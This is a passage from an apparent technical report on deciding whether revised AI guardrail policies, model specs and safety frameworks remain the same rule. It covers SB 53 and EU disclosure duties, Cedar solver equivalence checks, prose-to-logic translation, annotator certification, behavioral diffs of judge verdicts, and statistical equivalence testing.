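Some developers have duties to announce changes to their rules under California's SB 53 or the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and these duties could make false labels riskier. Both texts cover *safety frameworks*, company documents that describe how a developer assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. These frameworks are broader than guardrail policies, but audits of them have the same problem when a threshold or a required test changes.

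SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

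The EU chapter comes from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It is for providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the chairs who led the drafting, which describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The duties on revision compare as follows:

| | SB 53 | EU safety chapter |
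|---|---|---|
| Revisions covered | A "material modification" | Any update |
| What the developer must provide | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework with a changelog of how and why it changed, a version number and the date |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the provider confirms the update |
| Recipient | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Redactions | Allowed on grounds such as trade secrets and security | Not allowed |
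| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think the framework is inadequate |

SB 53 does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) noted soon after the law passed. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists only the original act as the source of the section that imposes the duty, so it shows no later amendment adding a definition. At least two readings are plausible. A modification could be material if it changes what the framework requires, which is close to content-fixed identity, or if it noticeably affects catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer moves final approval of a risk assessment from a committee to one executive. This changes a requirement, but the developer could argue that it has little effect on risk and so needs no published justification.

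California's act requires a large developer to declare in advance, in its framework, how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a new transparency report. The act has no matching requirement for changes to the framework itself. The framework must include any criteria that trigger updates, but a developer can state when it will revise the document without explaining which revisions it regards as material.

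Mislabeling carries some legal risk. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. A developer that publicly described a serious weakening of its framework as editorial might violate this provision. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a debatable label would probably be safe.

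The EU chapter requires a changelog for every update, whether or not the change is material. It applies a materiality test to reassessment instead. A provider must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give examples such as a serious incident, or a safety measure that has become much less effective. These are changes in the world that may call for a new rule, and they don't help an auditor decide whether two versions of the framework are the same.

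The chapter also covers a document closer to a model spec, the Model Report, which providers must give the AI Office. It describes the principles a model should follow, how the model should prioritize them and which topics it should refuse. It also includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Each updated report must have a changelog, version number and date. Providers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed.

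Outside auditors may see little of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to reduce risks, though they must keep detailed records for at least ten years. California requires more public disclosure, but if a developer redacts the passage that changed, an outside auditor can't check the label and would have to return INDETERMINATE. Developers there must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an authority that obtains it could still make the comparison.

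Neither text defines when two versions of a framework are the same. The EU chapter has criteria for comparing models, which define a "similarly safe or safer model", but none for comparing rules. A provider that changes "will not release" to "will aim not to release" has to record and explain the edit in its changelog, where it could call the edit a clarification. The AI Office would have both versions, their dates and the provider's reason. To decide whether compliance results from before and after the edit belong in one series, it would still have to choose what must stay fixed and judge for itself whether the new wording requires less.

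## Same meaning, same rule: proofs, translation into logic and expert reading

Someone has to compare what the two wordings require to check whether an edit labeled a clarification is one. Under the third account of rule identity, two versions are the same rule if they require, permit and exempt the same things, however they are worded. Versions 1 and 2 of the customer-data rule are then the same rule, and version 4 is a different one, whereas a hash of the text treats versions 1 and 2 as different and versions 1 and 4 as the same. This account also depends less on the keeper's honesty, because anyone with both texts can make the comparison and dispute the result.

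If two versions of a rule forbid the same actions, a judge that applies both correctly will flag the same ones, so meaning is a natural thing to hold constant when counting violations. The hard part is establishing what a text forbids. A computer can determine this for policies written in a suitable formal language, but for ordinary prose, people or language models have to do at least part of the work.

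### Searching for a request that only one version allows

Cedar is an open-source language for writing access rules as code. A program that applies Cedar policies allows a request if at least one *permit* policy matches it and no *forbid* policy does. Suppose the company's original approved list has two firms, one for payroll and one for hosting. An engineer could write version 1 as follows, treating the recipient as the resource:

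```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when {
  !context.customerData ||
  resource.internal ||
  resource in [Recipient::"Payroll", Recipient::"Hosting"]
};
```

The symbol "||" means "or", so the policy allows sends without customer data, sends inside the company and sends to the two listed firms. Version 4 has the same code with three more names. Write *c* for "contains customer data", *i* for "the recipient is internal", *r* for the recipient, and *L*₁ and *L*₄ for the two lists. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the versions become:

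allowed₁ = ¬*c* ∨ *i* ∨ (*r* ∈ *L*₁)

allowed₄ = ¬*c* ∨ *i* ∨ (*r* ∈ *L*₄)

An analyzer passes these formulas to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a given statement true. Here the statement is that allowed₁ and allowed₄ differ. Both versions allow any send that contains no customer data or stays inside the company, so they can differ only when *c* is true and *i* is false. The recipient must also be on exactly one of the lists. Since *L*₄ includes everyone on *L*₁, the solver returns a send of customer data to one of the three new firms, such as the analytics firm. That send is a *counterexample* to the claim that the versions are the same rule.

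For version 2, the engineer would write the same conditions in a different order:

allowed₂ = (*r* ∈ *L*₁) ∨ ¬*c* ∨ *i*

Suppose version 1 denies some send that version 2 allows. Because version 1 denies it, *c* is true, *i* is false and *r* is not on the list. Every condition in version 2 then fails, so version 2 also denies the send, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works with the versions swapped. The two versions therefore agree on every possible send, including sends to firms that don't exist yet, which tests on past cases could not establish.

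A counterexample can also help an auditor with old records. Versions 1 and 4 differ only in how they treat customer data sent to the three new firms. If the log stores the recipient, the auditor can pick out the 12 flags that version 4 would not have produced.

### What the Cedar analyzer decides, and under what limits

*Cedar* (2024) describes how to translate policies into formulas and proves that the solver finds no counterexample exactly when two policies agree on all well-formed inputs. The proof establishes *soundness*, meaning that policies the analyzer reports as equivalent are equivalent (no false merges). It also establishes *completeness*, meaning that every reported difference corresponds to a request that could occur (no false splits).

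Completeness takes extra work because a solver may produce impossible situations. Cedar lets engineers put users into teams and teams into larger teams. If a policy requires team A to belong to team B and B to belong to A, it can never allow anything, since valid data has no such loops. A solver without that information would still find an "allowed" request and report a false difference. *Cedar*'s translation prevents this by adding the condition that no team contains itself, applied only to the teams and users that the policies refer to. This is enough because the policies don't depend on any others. A formula about all teams can make the solver time out or return "unknown".

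*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extended the proofs to the full language, checked them in Lean, and added a component that turns the solver's answer into a concrete request. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications. The typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the largest application, with 15 policies and 448 queries, took seven seconds. A company could easily run such a check at every revision. Building the analyzer took much longer, with 158 hours spent on the models and 505 on the proofs, so tools of this quality will probably exist for only a few widely used languages.

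AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that labels a new set of policies "equivalent", "more permissive", "less permissive" or "incomparable" to the old one. Two sets are incomparable when each allows something the other denies. Unlike a major version number, these labels show whether a change loosened or tightened the policies.

In AWS's example, a photo app lets users view and comment on their own photos and on public image files. An engineer splits this policy into three for readability. The first gives owners access to their photos, the second gives everyone access to image files, and the third blocks access to private files. The tool reports that the new set, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive than the original, because the third policy also blocks owners from their own private photos. Attaching the restriction to the second policy alone makes the new set equivalent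 to the original. Moving an exception was harmless in version 2 of the customer-data rule, but here a similar edit took away a permission.

"Equivalent" is a strong result, but it rests on several conditions:

- The company has to supply a schema, which lists the types of users, resources and actions. The proof covers only requests that fit it.
- The stored data must be well formed, with no loops among groups and no references to missing entries.
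- Torlak's proofs assume that the solver itself is correct.
- The proofs cover a Lean model. The production service is a separate program in Rust, which engineers test against the model every day on random inputs.

The analyzer can also miss a change if the approved list is stored outside the policy. Torlak defines two sets of policies as equivalent if they make the same decision whenever the request and the stored data are the same. Suppose the company keeps approved firms in a group, and its Cedar policy allows sends to members of that group. The policy code is then identical in versions 1 and 4, so the analyzer would correctly return "equivalent" for the code, even though the group's membership has changed. An auditor who relied on that result would make the same false merge as with a hash of the text. To expose the change, the company would have to write each version's list into its policy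 before comparing them.

### When the new version permits nothing new

Some decisions don't require full equivalence. A security team might let an edit through without review as long as it gives agents no new permissions. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define this relation for policies on high-risk actions by AI agents:

Allow(new) ⊆ Allow(old)

Allow(·) is the set of actions that a policy permits, and the relation must hold for every instruction, body of evidence, context and time. A solver can test the relation by searching for a request that only the new version allows, but a later version number or a longer list of rules doesn't establish it. Wu and colleagues describe an existing system, Progent, that uses a solver this way. Progent automatically accepts updates that narrow an agent's permissions and requires separate approval for updates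 that expand them.

The reverse relation, in which everything the old version allowed is still allowed, is just as easy to test:

| Relation | Counterexample | Version 1 to 4 | Version 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | A request that only one version allows | Fails | Fails |
| Permits nothing new | A request that only the new version allows | Fails | Holds |
| Keeps old permissions | A request that only the old version allows | Holds | Fails |

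A company that wants to keep using an old approval needs the third relation, not the second. For example, removing the payroll processor from the approved list permits nothing new, but it means the weekly payroll transfer is no longer permitted.

Wu and colleagues make the same point about *execution grants*, which are single-use permissions for one exact action. A system issues a grant after checking the action against the policy and the required evidence, and checks again when the agent tries to use it. They require the policy version at the second check to be exactly the same as at the first. Proving that a new version permits nothing new is not enough, because it may have withdrawn the permission behind the grant. Even the rewording from version 1 to version 2 would therefore normally void a grant.

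This is strict, but it makes sense for an action that is about to happen. Voiding a grant only requires the system to check the action again under the current policy; it doesn't forbid the action. An automated check takes little work, while reusing a grant by mistake could send money or data to the wrong place. When the approval came from a person, repeating it takes more work, so a proof that the old permissions survive is more useful.

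When a revision "permits nothing new", auditors can make a limited comparison of violation counts even though the two versions are different rules. Suppose the company goes from version 4 back to version 1. If the agents' behavior stays the same and the judge applies both versions correctly, the number of flags can rise, for example from 48 to 60, but it can't fall. If it falls to 40, the rule change isn't the reason, and an auditor can look for the cause in the agents' behavior, their mix of tasks, the judge or chance.

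### Translating prose into logic

Model specs, constitutions and many guardrail policies are prose, so someone has to translate them into logic before a solver can compare them. Version 3 of the customer-data rule uses the phrase "should avoid", but Cedar can only allow or deny a request. If the translator treats the phrase as a prohibition, the solver proves that versions 1 and 3 are equivalent. If the translator treats it as advice, the solver proves that version 3 allows every send to an outside firm. Both proofs are valid, so the result depends on how the translator reads "should avoid".

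*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models to translate sentences about access into a graph. Its links represent permissions, prohibitions, automatic responses to events, and membership of groups. Before any links are extracted, one model rewrites ambiguous sentences, for example by splitting a compound sentence or supplying a missing subject. This step changed between 19% and 40% of the sentences, depending on the collection. Another model checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. The pipeline therefore has to judge whether sentences mean the same before it produces any logic, although the logic was supposed to replace that judgment.

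Habib and colleagues tested the pipeline on 714 sentences from documents about health records, conference management and course registration. Its output exactly matched the correct answer for 97.3% to 99.6% of sentences, depending on the document collection. But comparing two policies may require every sentence to be right. If errors were independent, the pipeline would get every sentence of a 50-sentence policy right between about 25% and 82% of the time.

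An error that appears in both versions may cancel out. It is more concerning if the models translate a reworded sentence differently, because the solver would then report a change in the rule when only the wording had changed. To bound this risk, Habib and colleagues ran paraphrased sentences through the pipeline, and they describe its accuracy as specific to the wording and the benchmark. An auditor comparing two versions needs to know whether the models translate both equally well, and a good score on the old version is only weak evidence that they do.

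Translation errors can also hide a real change or give an agent too much access. Habib and colleagues planted errors in finished graphs to test their automatic checks. The checks caught 99.7% of 918 structural errors, but only 37.7% of plausible-looking errors that widened someone's access. In the customer-data rule, such an error might turn "processors on the approved list" into "processors", and the graph would look normal while giving unapproved processors access. Habib and colleagues intend their output for expert review, which these results support.

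### Checking rules without leaving English

Xie and colleagues argue that model specs lose their meaning when they are translated into formal languages. These languages tend to blur the differences between "may", "must" and "should", and between permissions, defaults, exceptions and soft obligations. Even recognizing a rule takes interpretation. For example, "the assistant may refuse" grants a permission, while "the assistant may encounter errors" only describes a possibility. Their system, VeriSpec, therefore keeps the rules in English and uses a language model as the checker.

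Each rule in VeriSpec has a precondition, a postcondition, a label that points to the passage in the document, and an authority level that determines whether the rule overrides another in a conflict. For example, one rule has the precondition "given a text transformation task" and the postcondition that the model changes only the parts of the text it was asked to change.

VeriSpec then groups related rules at the same authority level and has the model look for conflicts. To report one, the model must describe a situation in which both rules' preconditions hold, explain why no response could satisfy both postconditions, and show that the surrounding definitions, exceptions and examples don't resolve the conflict. In one confirmed case, a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks for explanatory comments to be added and for a reply containing only code. The rule that the rest of the code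 must be left alone then conflicts with another rule that calls for code that runs.

VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts among the 405 rules in the August 2026 Model Spec, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. The run cost about $56. When the same model examined the same groups of rules without having to give the argument VeriSpec requires, it reported 221 conflicts, of which reviewers confirmed only three.

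VeriSpec looks for conflicts within one version of a document, and Xie and colleagues didn't use it to compare versions. Its format could help with that, though this is only an inference. An auditor could extract the rules from both versions, pair those that cover the same behavior, and ask a model for a situation and a response that one version permits and the other forbids. The language model would replace the solver in this search. The format might reveal changes that are easy to miss in the text. If OpenAI moved a rule from the user level to the root level, for example, its precondition and postcondition would stay the same, but it would now override rules that previously overrode it.

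Such a comparison would be much weaker than a proof. Reviewers rejected eight of VeriSpec's 13 reports, so people would probably have to check every reported difference. A result of "no difference found" would be harder to assess. Nobody can say how many conflicts VeriSpec missed in the Model Spec without a complete list of the real ones, and the same would be true of differences missed between versions.

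### Three readers and six dimensions

People can also compare the two texts directly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests how model judges respond to the wording of a safety policy, which required rewrites that definitely kept the policy's meaning. Three annotators independently compared each rewrite with the original on six dimensions, marking each as preserved, weakened or broken. They gave an overall judgment only afterwards, so that it wouldn't influence those ratings. A pair counted as equivalent only if all three annotators marked all six dimensions as preserved.

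The last column below applies their dimensions to the customer-data rule:

| Dimension | What has to stay the same | An edit that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic force | The strength of "must", "should" or "may" | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" |
| Scope | The behavior covered | "Customer data" becomes "customers' payment data" |
| Exceptions | The exceptions and what triggers them | Three firms join the approved list |
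| Burden of proof | Who has to justify the action | The auditor must show that a firm is not on the list, where the agent used to have to show that it was |
| Default rule | The verdict when the facts are unclear | Unclear cases now pass |
| Risk threshold | How serious an action must be to count | Only large transfers count |

Rating the change on separate dimensions is clearly better than only labelling it "editorial". A regulator who thinks version 3 changed the rule can point to deontic force (whether the rule requires, permits or forbids something), and the company then has to defend its rating on that dimension. The procedure also covers the approved list, as long as the annotators receive both versions of the list.

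Weng and colleagues had annotators rate 500 pairs. Some rewrites were meant to keep the meaning and only restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions. The annotators accepted 97% of these at the first attempt, and a model rewrote the rest until the same annotators accepted them. This suggests that three readers can usually agree that a short, harmless edit keeps the meaning.

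It's less clear that the annotators would notice a harmful rewrite. Other rewrites were meant to change a dimension, for example by weakening "must not" to "should avoid", but the annotators still rated 30% of these "preserved" on all six dimensions. Either the model that wrote them failed to make the intended change or the annotators missed it. If they missed it, a company using this procedure could merge different rules after three people had signed off.

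One of Weng and colleagues' examples of an equivalent word substitution may change the rule's meaning. The original clause forbids an agent to share private information "without verified authorization". The reworded clause forbids it to disclose confidential data "without confirmed consent". But a manager can authorize a disclosure that the customer never consented to. A reader who generally accepts these phrases as synonyms might still give different verdicts on that disclosure under the two clauses.

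Even a correct certificate shows only that the two texts mean the same thing. Before pooling records made under versions 1 and 2, the company also has to check that its judge applies both versions the same way, because Weng and colleagues found that some model judges changed some of their verdicts after certified rewrites.

### Long documents, vague terms and worked examples

Weng and colleagues used a policy with six criteria. They note that annotation effort grows in proportion to a policy's length, and they don't extend their findings to documents with hundreds of clauses. Applying their procedure to all 405 rules in the Model Spec would take 7,290 ratings. At five minutes per rule for each annotator, that is about 100 hours of reading for every revision. If a revision reworded every rule without changing any meaning, and 3% of the rewrites failed at the first attempt, as in their test,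 about 12 rules would need another round.

Reading only the edited sentences would take less work but could miss indirect effects. A new rule may override or conflict with an old one whose text hasn't changed, and 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs. In VeriSpec, Xie and colleagues reduced the Model Spec to 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, so an auditor might reread only the groups that contain an edit. This would miss interactions between groups, but it seems a reasonable compromise for a document of that size.

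Vague terms cause trouble even in formal policies. In the Cedar code above, context.customerData is either true or false, and some person or program has to set it. If the company starts to count scrambled email addresses as customer data, the verdicts on some sends will change, even though the solver still proves the policies equivalent. Vagueness may matter less to human readers who are only comparing versions. If "reasonable" appears in both, they can agree that the edit didn't change it without agreeing on what it means. But the records stay comparable only if the judge also keeps interpreting the word the same way.

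Readers can disagree about what a single sentence means. A second annotator independently classified the sentences that Habib and colleagues used, for example as permissions or prohibitions. Agreement was 0.84 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For rules about automatic responses to events, it fell as low as 0.21 in one collection, which had only six such rules. Six rules are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the disagreement is a reason for any certification procedure to offer "uncertain" as well as "same" and "different".

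Worked examples are probably the hardest part of a model spec to compare. Most of the 221 conflicts reported without an argument were invalid because they were resolved by an exception, an example, an authority level or a response compatible with both rules. Annotators who see only two versions of a sentence lack this context, so they could approve an edit without noticing that an example deleted elsewhere changes how the rule applies. They need to compare each rule with its definitions, exceptions and examples, which takes longer to read.

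Even with the full context, readers may disagree about what an example contributes. Suppose the company's policy includes a note that giving a courier a customer's address is not a violation, and a later version omits it. One reader might say the company has removed an exception. Another might say the note only illustrated the rule, so sharing the address with the courier is still allowed. The sentence stating the rule doesn't settle this, but the company can give its judge the courier case under each version and compare the verdicts.

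## Same decisions, same rule: comparing versions by their verdicts

Running the courier case under both versions settles whether the deleted note matters to that judge, without anyone having to agree on what the note meant. On the fourth account of rule identity, two versions are the same rule if they lead to the same verdicts. With the judge *J* held fixed, versions *r* and *s* agree on a set of cases *C* if

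*J*(*r*, *c*) = *J*(*s*, *c*) for every case *c* in *C*

An audit that tracks violations counts verdicts, so requiring both versions to give the same verdicts is very close to what comparable records require. If the old and new versions flag the same 60 actions in a month, the company can continue its series however much the wording changed. The comparison doesn't rely on the keeper's labels or on translating the rules into logic. It also works for vague words such as "reasonable", because the judge has to choose a reading in each case.

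The result of comparing two versions depends on the judge and the cases as well as the rule. Versions 1 and 3 of the customer-data rule may lead to the same verdicts from a strict judge but different verdicts from a lenient one. Versions 1 and 4 produce the same count in any month when no agent sends customer data to the three newly approved firms.

### How to run a behavioral diff

A *behavioral diff* compares two rule versions by the verdicts each produces on the same cases. It has five steps:

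1. Freeze a set of cases, with all the context the judge needs, before anyone sees the new verdicts.
2. Fix the judge and all its settings.
3. Run the judge on every case under the old version and again under the new one.
4. Repeat both runs several times, to measure how often the judge changes its verdict when the rule stays the same.
5. List the cases that are newly allowed, newly denied or newly reviewed, meaning that they now go to a person.

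Engineers already compare versions this way for access permissions. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that replays the last 90 days of access attempts under the current and proposed policies, then lists the access that users would gain or lose. The tool handles at most 5,000 logged attempts, which would be enough for a company whose agents take 1,000 actions a month. It reports a result as unknown when it lacks the information to evaluate an attempt. Auditors should also record undecided cases as unknown, because a case that the judge couldn't decide under either version is not evidence that the versions agree.

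Running the old version again alongside the new one isolates the latest change, which comparing against the verdicts already in the log may not do. Uber, which built a similar tool, points out that logged verdicts reflect whatever policies were in force at the time. If the company updated its approved list twice during the 90 days, comparing the logged verdicts with the new version's would mix three changes together.

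For some types of access, Uber's tool stores each combination of user, action and resource only once, which helps it produce a report in about 30 seconds. This is enough to warn an engineer that someone will lose access. An auditor tracking a trend also has to keep the number of times each combination occurred to know how the count of flags will change, because one changed combination could account for a single flag a month or for hundreds.

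### Decision diffs and replay in VeriWeave Govern

*VeriWeave Govern*, by Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, describes a system that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. It denies an action if any matching rule prohibits it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a matching rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions. The system doesn't use a language model to decide, so the same request, evidence, policy and evaluation time always give the same verdict, which makes step 4 unnecessary.

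Before a new policy takes effect, a team can run frozen cases against it and inspect what Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call a "decision diff". Suppose the company adds a rule that every approved processor must have a signed data agreement on file. A comparison of the texts shows only the new sentence, but the decision diff shows which of the weekly transfers will now wait for a person.

The label "newly reviewed" can hide the direction of a change, because it covers actions that the old version allowed and actions that it denied. Storing both verdicts avoids this:

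| Old verdict | New verdict: allow | New verdict: review | New verdict: deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | No change | Stricter | Stricter |
| Review | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
| Deny | More lenient | More lenient | No change |

Replaying old requests under the policy that governed them helps auditors tell a changed rule from a mistaken verdict. The March send to the analytics firm, for example, would get "deny" under version 1 and "allow" under version 4. *Quipu* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on a database that keeps past states of its rules and data. All 50 accepted decisions got the same verdict under the original rule, and all 50 failed under an amended one. An auditor who had only the amended rule would have wrongly counted all 50 as errors.

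*Faramesh* (2026) stresses that replay, which rechecks past actions without carrying them out again, needs complete records. *Quipu*'s database stores the verdict on a refused request but not the change the agent tried to make, so the test could not rejudge the six refusals. A company with such a log could find newly denied requests but not newly allowed ones, which are usually more worrying.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their system on 60,000 synthetic cases, some involving policies that changed over time. It gave the correct verdict in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped. When they switched off the replay of old policy versions, accuracy fell to about 91.6%, and the system wrongly allowed about 4,000 actions. The answer key followed the same logic as the system, so its high accuracy is unsurprising, but the drop shows how much harm applying the wrong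 version can do.

The system did less well on 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labeled the scenarios independently and agreed on every one, and the system matched them on 80%. In the other 30, it flagged the action for review when both people would have allowed it. If an old and a new policy both required these unnecessary reviews, a diff would show no change in those 30 cases, even though both versions were wrong. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues published no measurements of the decision diff itself, so it's unclear how many harmful edits a team would catch with it.

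### Subtracting the judge's own noise

When the judge is a language model, some verdicts flip even though the rule stays the same. Weng and colleagues correct for this with a subtraction:

excess flips = flips between versions − flips between repeat runs

If 8% of verdicts differ between the two versions and 5% differ when the judge sees the same version twice, the rule change accounts for about 3 percentage points. In 1,000 cases, 80 verdicts would differ, about 50 of them even without the rule change. The subtraction doesn't show which cases make up the other 30. To find them, an auditor can look for cases where the verdict stays the same across repeated runs of each version but differs between the two.

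Weng and colleagues measure the noise by running each case three times under the original policy and comparing the three possible pairs of runs. If a case gets "safe", "safe" and "unsafe", two of its three pairs disagree. Weng and colleagues then average the share of disagreeing pairs over all cases.

Measuring noise only under the old version can hide a real change. Suppose the judge flags a certain case with probability *p* under the old version and *q* under the new one, and all runs are independent. The chance of a flip between the versions is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The chance of a flip between repeat runs is 2*p*(1 − *p*) under the old version and 2*q*(1 − *q*) under the new one. If the auditor subtracts the average of these two noise rates, the result is:

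(*p* − *q*)²

This is zero only if the judge flags the case equally often under both versions. Suppose the judge flags an unclear case half the time under the old version and always under a clearer new one. The verdict then differs half the time between versions and half the time between repeat runs of the old version, so subtracting only the old version's noise leaves zero. Subtracting the average noise of the two versions leaves 0.25. Many revisions aim to make a rule clearer, so it's worth repeating the runs under both versions.

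Detecting small effects requires fairly large samples. Weng and colleagues calculate that, with 5% noise, an auditor needs 185 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of five percentage points, and 477 cases for an excess of three.

Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the new version flags 15 actions that the old one passed, and passes 15 that the old one flagged, the monthly total stays at 60 even though a quarter of the flags now come from different actions. The flips may stop cancelling out if the agents' tasks change. An auditor should therefore report the number of flips as well as the change in the total.

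### What zero differences can show

Suppose the judge is free of noise and the two versions agree on all *n* cases in a sample. They may still differ on cases outside it. If they differ on a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* independent cases include none of these is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the exact upper bound that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for trials in which no patient has a side effect:

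*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For samples of more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends:

| Cases, all with matching verdicts | 95% upper bound on the share that differ | Changed verdicts this allows per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The longer approved list changes the verdict on 12 of the company's 1,000 monthly actions. A random sample of 100 actions would miss all 12 about 30% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them about 3% of the time. After testing only 100 cases, the company could easily conclude that versions 1 and 4 were the same rule, then see its flags fall by a fifth.

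The bound holds only if the cases are independent. An auditor learns little more from a hundred copies of the weekly payroll transfer than from one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated their 60,000 cases in 30 batches and calculated their margins of error from the batches, to avoid treating each case as an independent draw from real use.

The sample must also resemble the cases the auditor applies the result to. In the legal scenarios, the system allowed none of the 70 actions that the two people would have reviewed or denied. The 3/*n* rule puts its rate of wrongly allowing such actions below about 4%, but only for scenarios like those tested. If the company samples actions from its payroll department, the bound doesn't cover a marketing department that starts using agents a month later.

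### Testing for sameness with a preset margin

A noisy judge will rarely produce zero flips. With 5% noise, 300 cases give about 15 flips even if the rule hasn't changed. An auditor who instead runs an ordinary significance test can't conclude that the versions are the same just because it finds no significant difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe that inference as one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A test can fail to find a difference because there isn't one that matters, or because the sample is too small or the data too variable. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) observes, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". If auditors accepted a non-significant result as evidence of sameness, a company that wanted to keep its series going would have a reason to test as few cases as possible.

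An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first states the largest difference that would be too small to matter, called the margin. The test then has to rule out both a rise and a fall larger than that. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. If the judge flags *b* cases only under the old version and *c* only under the new one, and the two numbers are close, the interval for the change in the flag rate is approximately:

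(*c* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.645 × √(*b* + *c*)/*n*

Suppose the company sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points and 2% of verdicts flip:

| | 300 cases | 6,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only under the old version | 4 | 63 |
| Flagged only under the new version | 2 | 57 |
| Change in the flag rate, in points | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 90% interval, in points | −2.0 to +0.7 | −0.4 to +0.2 |
| Equivalent within 0.5 points | Not shown | Yes |

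An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either sample. But the smaller sample is still consistent with a fall from 6% to 4%, which would remove a third of the flags. Even if the flips balanced exactly, the company would need about 2,200 cases to get the interval inside the margin. It would need fewer if it took the majority verdict of several runs, which removes some of the noise.

Tomek and colleagues say that the margin depends on the context and on what people will do with the result, and that researchers should state and justify it. A margin of half a point is five of the company's 60 monthly flags, which would be too loose if managers planned to count a drop of five flags as an improvement.

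The auditor also has to choose the margin before seeing the data. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares language models by their pass or fail verdicts on 635 rules, with a preset margin of five points. One pair of setups met that margin. A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed a margin of seven points, and one involving GPT-4.1 a margin of 12. Anyone free to pick the margin afterwards could have declared all three pairs equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore treats margins calculated from the data merely as statements about which effects the data exclude.

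According to the same work, effects too small for a test to exclude can build up over repeated rounds. If ten revisions each lower the flag rate by 0.4 points, every new version could pass as equivalent to the one before it, while the rate falls from 6% to 2%. An auditor should also compare each new version with the original.

### Finding cases that reveal a difference

Random cases measure how often two versions differ, but many are so easy that almost any version would give the same verdict. To find where the versions differ, an auditor needs cases near the boundary of the rule. VeriWeave Govern can generate some of these by working out which changes to a request would alter the decision. In one example, the system sends an allowed action to review if its supporting evidence is removed, and denies it if it would send secret data outside the company. A team can rerun these variants after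 each policy update.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) created hard cases for model specs by setting values against each other. The researchers took 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, sampled 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph with no caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. In other versions of a request, the user favored one of the values, which made it harder to answer neutrally.

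Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to over 300,000 of these scenarios. A Claude model scored each response on both of the scenario's values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. If six responses score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, their threshold for high disagreement. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

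Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, with three models voting as judges. They counted the scenarios in which all five responses failed, treating responses the judges found ambiguous as failures. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. They summarize these results as 5 to 13 times more violations where models disagree. They reason that five very different responses would normally include an acceptable one, so if all five fail, the rules may conflict. For example, the instruction to assume good intentions can clash with safety limits when a researcher asks for risky information.

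An auditor could run the old and new versions of a rule on the scenarios where models disagree most. This could make changed verdicts much easier to find, though that is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues studied only one version of the Model Spec. Suppose an edit changes the verdict on 0.1% of ordinary cases and 2% of the selected ones. A sample of 300 ordinary cases would have a 26% chance of including at least one change, while 300 selected cases would almost certainly include one. The auditor would still need a random sample for the 3/*n* bound and the equivalence test, because the selected cases can't be used to estimate how often verdicts will change in practice.

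### When disagreement and agreement mislead

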